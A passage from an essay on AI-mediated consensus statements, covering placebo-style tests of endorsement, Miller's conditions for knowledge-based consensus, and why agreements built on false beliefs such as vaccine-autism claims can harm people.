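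Experimenters could test endorsement with something like a placebo. They would have the same model write an empty statement, as long and as polished as the real one, and show each participant one of the two. If people endorsed the empty statement just as strongly, we would learn very little from a high rating for the real one. To test the effect of fluency, experimenters could have the model polish the prose of a human mediator's statement without changing what it ruled out, and measure how much its rating rose.

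Endorsement would still be necessary for some purposes, because a statement that the creationist rejects is not common ground, however precise it is. But researchers should report how much a statement rules out alongside how many people accept it, because a mediator can always improve one by worsening the other.

### When one side is wrong

The Earth is about four and a half billion years old, so if the two agreed that it is younger, their answer would be wrong. Averaging the geologist's figure and the other party's gives roughly 2.3 billion years, which neither has any reason to believe. Even if the geologist only suspended judgment, he would give up something he knows. Levi holds that disagreement alone is not a sufficient reason to open one's mind on a question. The geologist can therefore reasonably keep his view while still looking for shared premises.

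Agreement among larger numbers of people doesn't prove them right either. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, notes that even scientists can reach a consensus because they share a bias or a common enemy. Miller argues that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it, and gives three conditions: the members are socially calibrated (roughly, they share terms and standards of evidence), several lines of evidence seem to agree, and the members are socially diverse. Geologists' agreement about the age of the Earth meets the second condition, since independent dating methods give the same result. A joint statement about its age by our geologist and creationist would fail the first, even if both fully endorsed it, because they don't share standards of evidence.

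An agreement about what to do can be valuable even if one party is wrong, as long as the action doesn't depend on the error. Under the statement about lessons and exams, children would learn what geologists have found and how they found it, so the creationist's mistake about the Earth would do little harm to anyone's education.

Suppose a parent wrongly believes that a vaccine causes autism, and a mediator gets the parent and a doctor to agree to delay every injection by two years. The plan is specific, each has a reason for accepting it, and it meets Sunstein's standard. But it leaves the child unprotected for two years because of a false belief, so a mediator that reported it as a success would be using the wrong measure.

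Dryzek and Niemeyer see the difficulty and say that a defensible meta-consensus would exclude "crackpot science". They suggest that people should not admit a claim as credible if only partisans have funded or carried out the science behind it. On climate change, this would exclude both research paid for by fossil fuel companies and the most alarmist work by environmental campaigners. The same rule might exclude research by creationist organisations that require their members to affirm Noah's flood. But a creationist could reply that geologists are partisans too, committed in advance to natural causes. To answer her, a mediator would have to rely on a view about which commitments distort research, and that view is itself an evidential standard.

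Where a false belief could hurt people, a mediator can't both stay neutral about evidence and guarantee a good result. Organisers would do better to say beforehand which factual claims a joint statement may not contradict, and who will check them. The doctor and the parent could then negotiate when and where the injections happen, who explains the side effects, and how the clinic will respond if the child falls ill, but not whether the vaccine causes autism.
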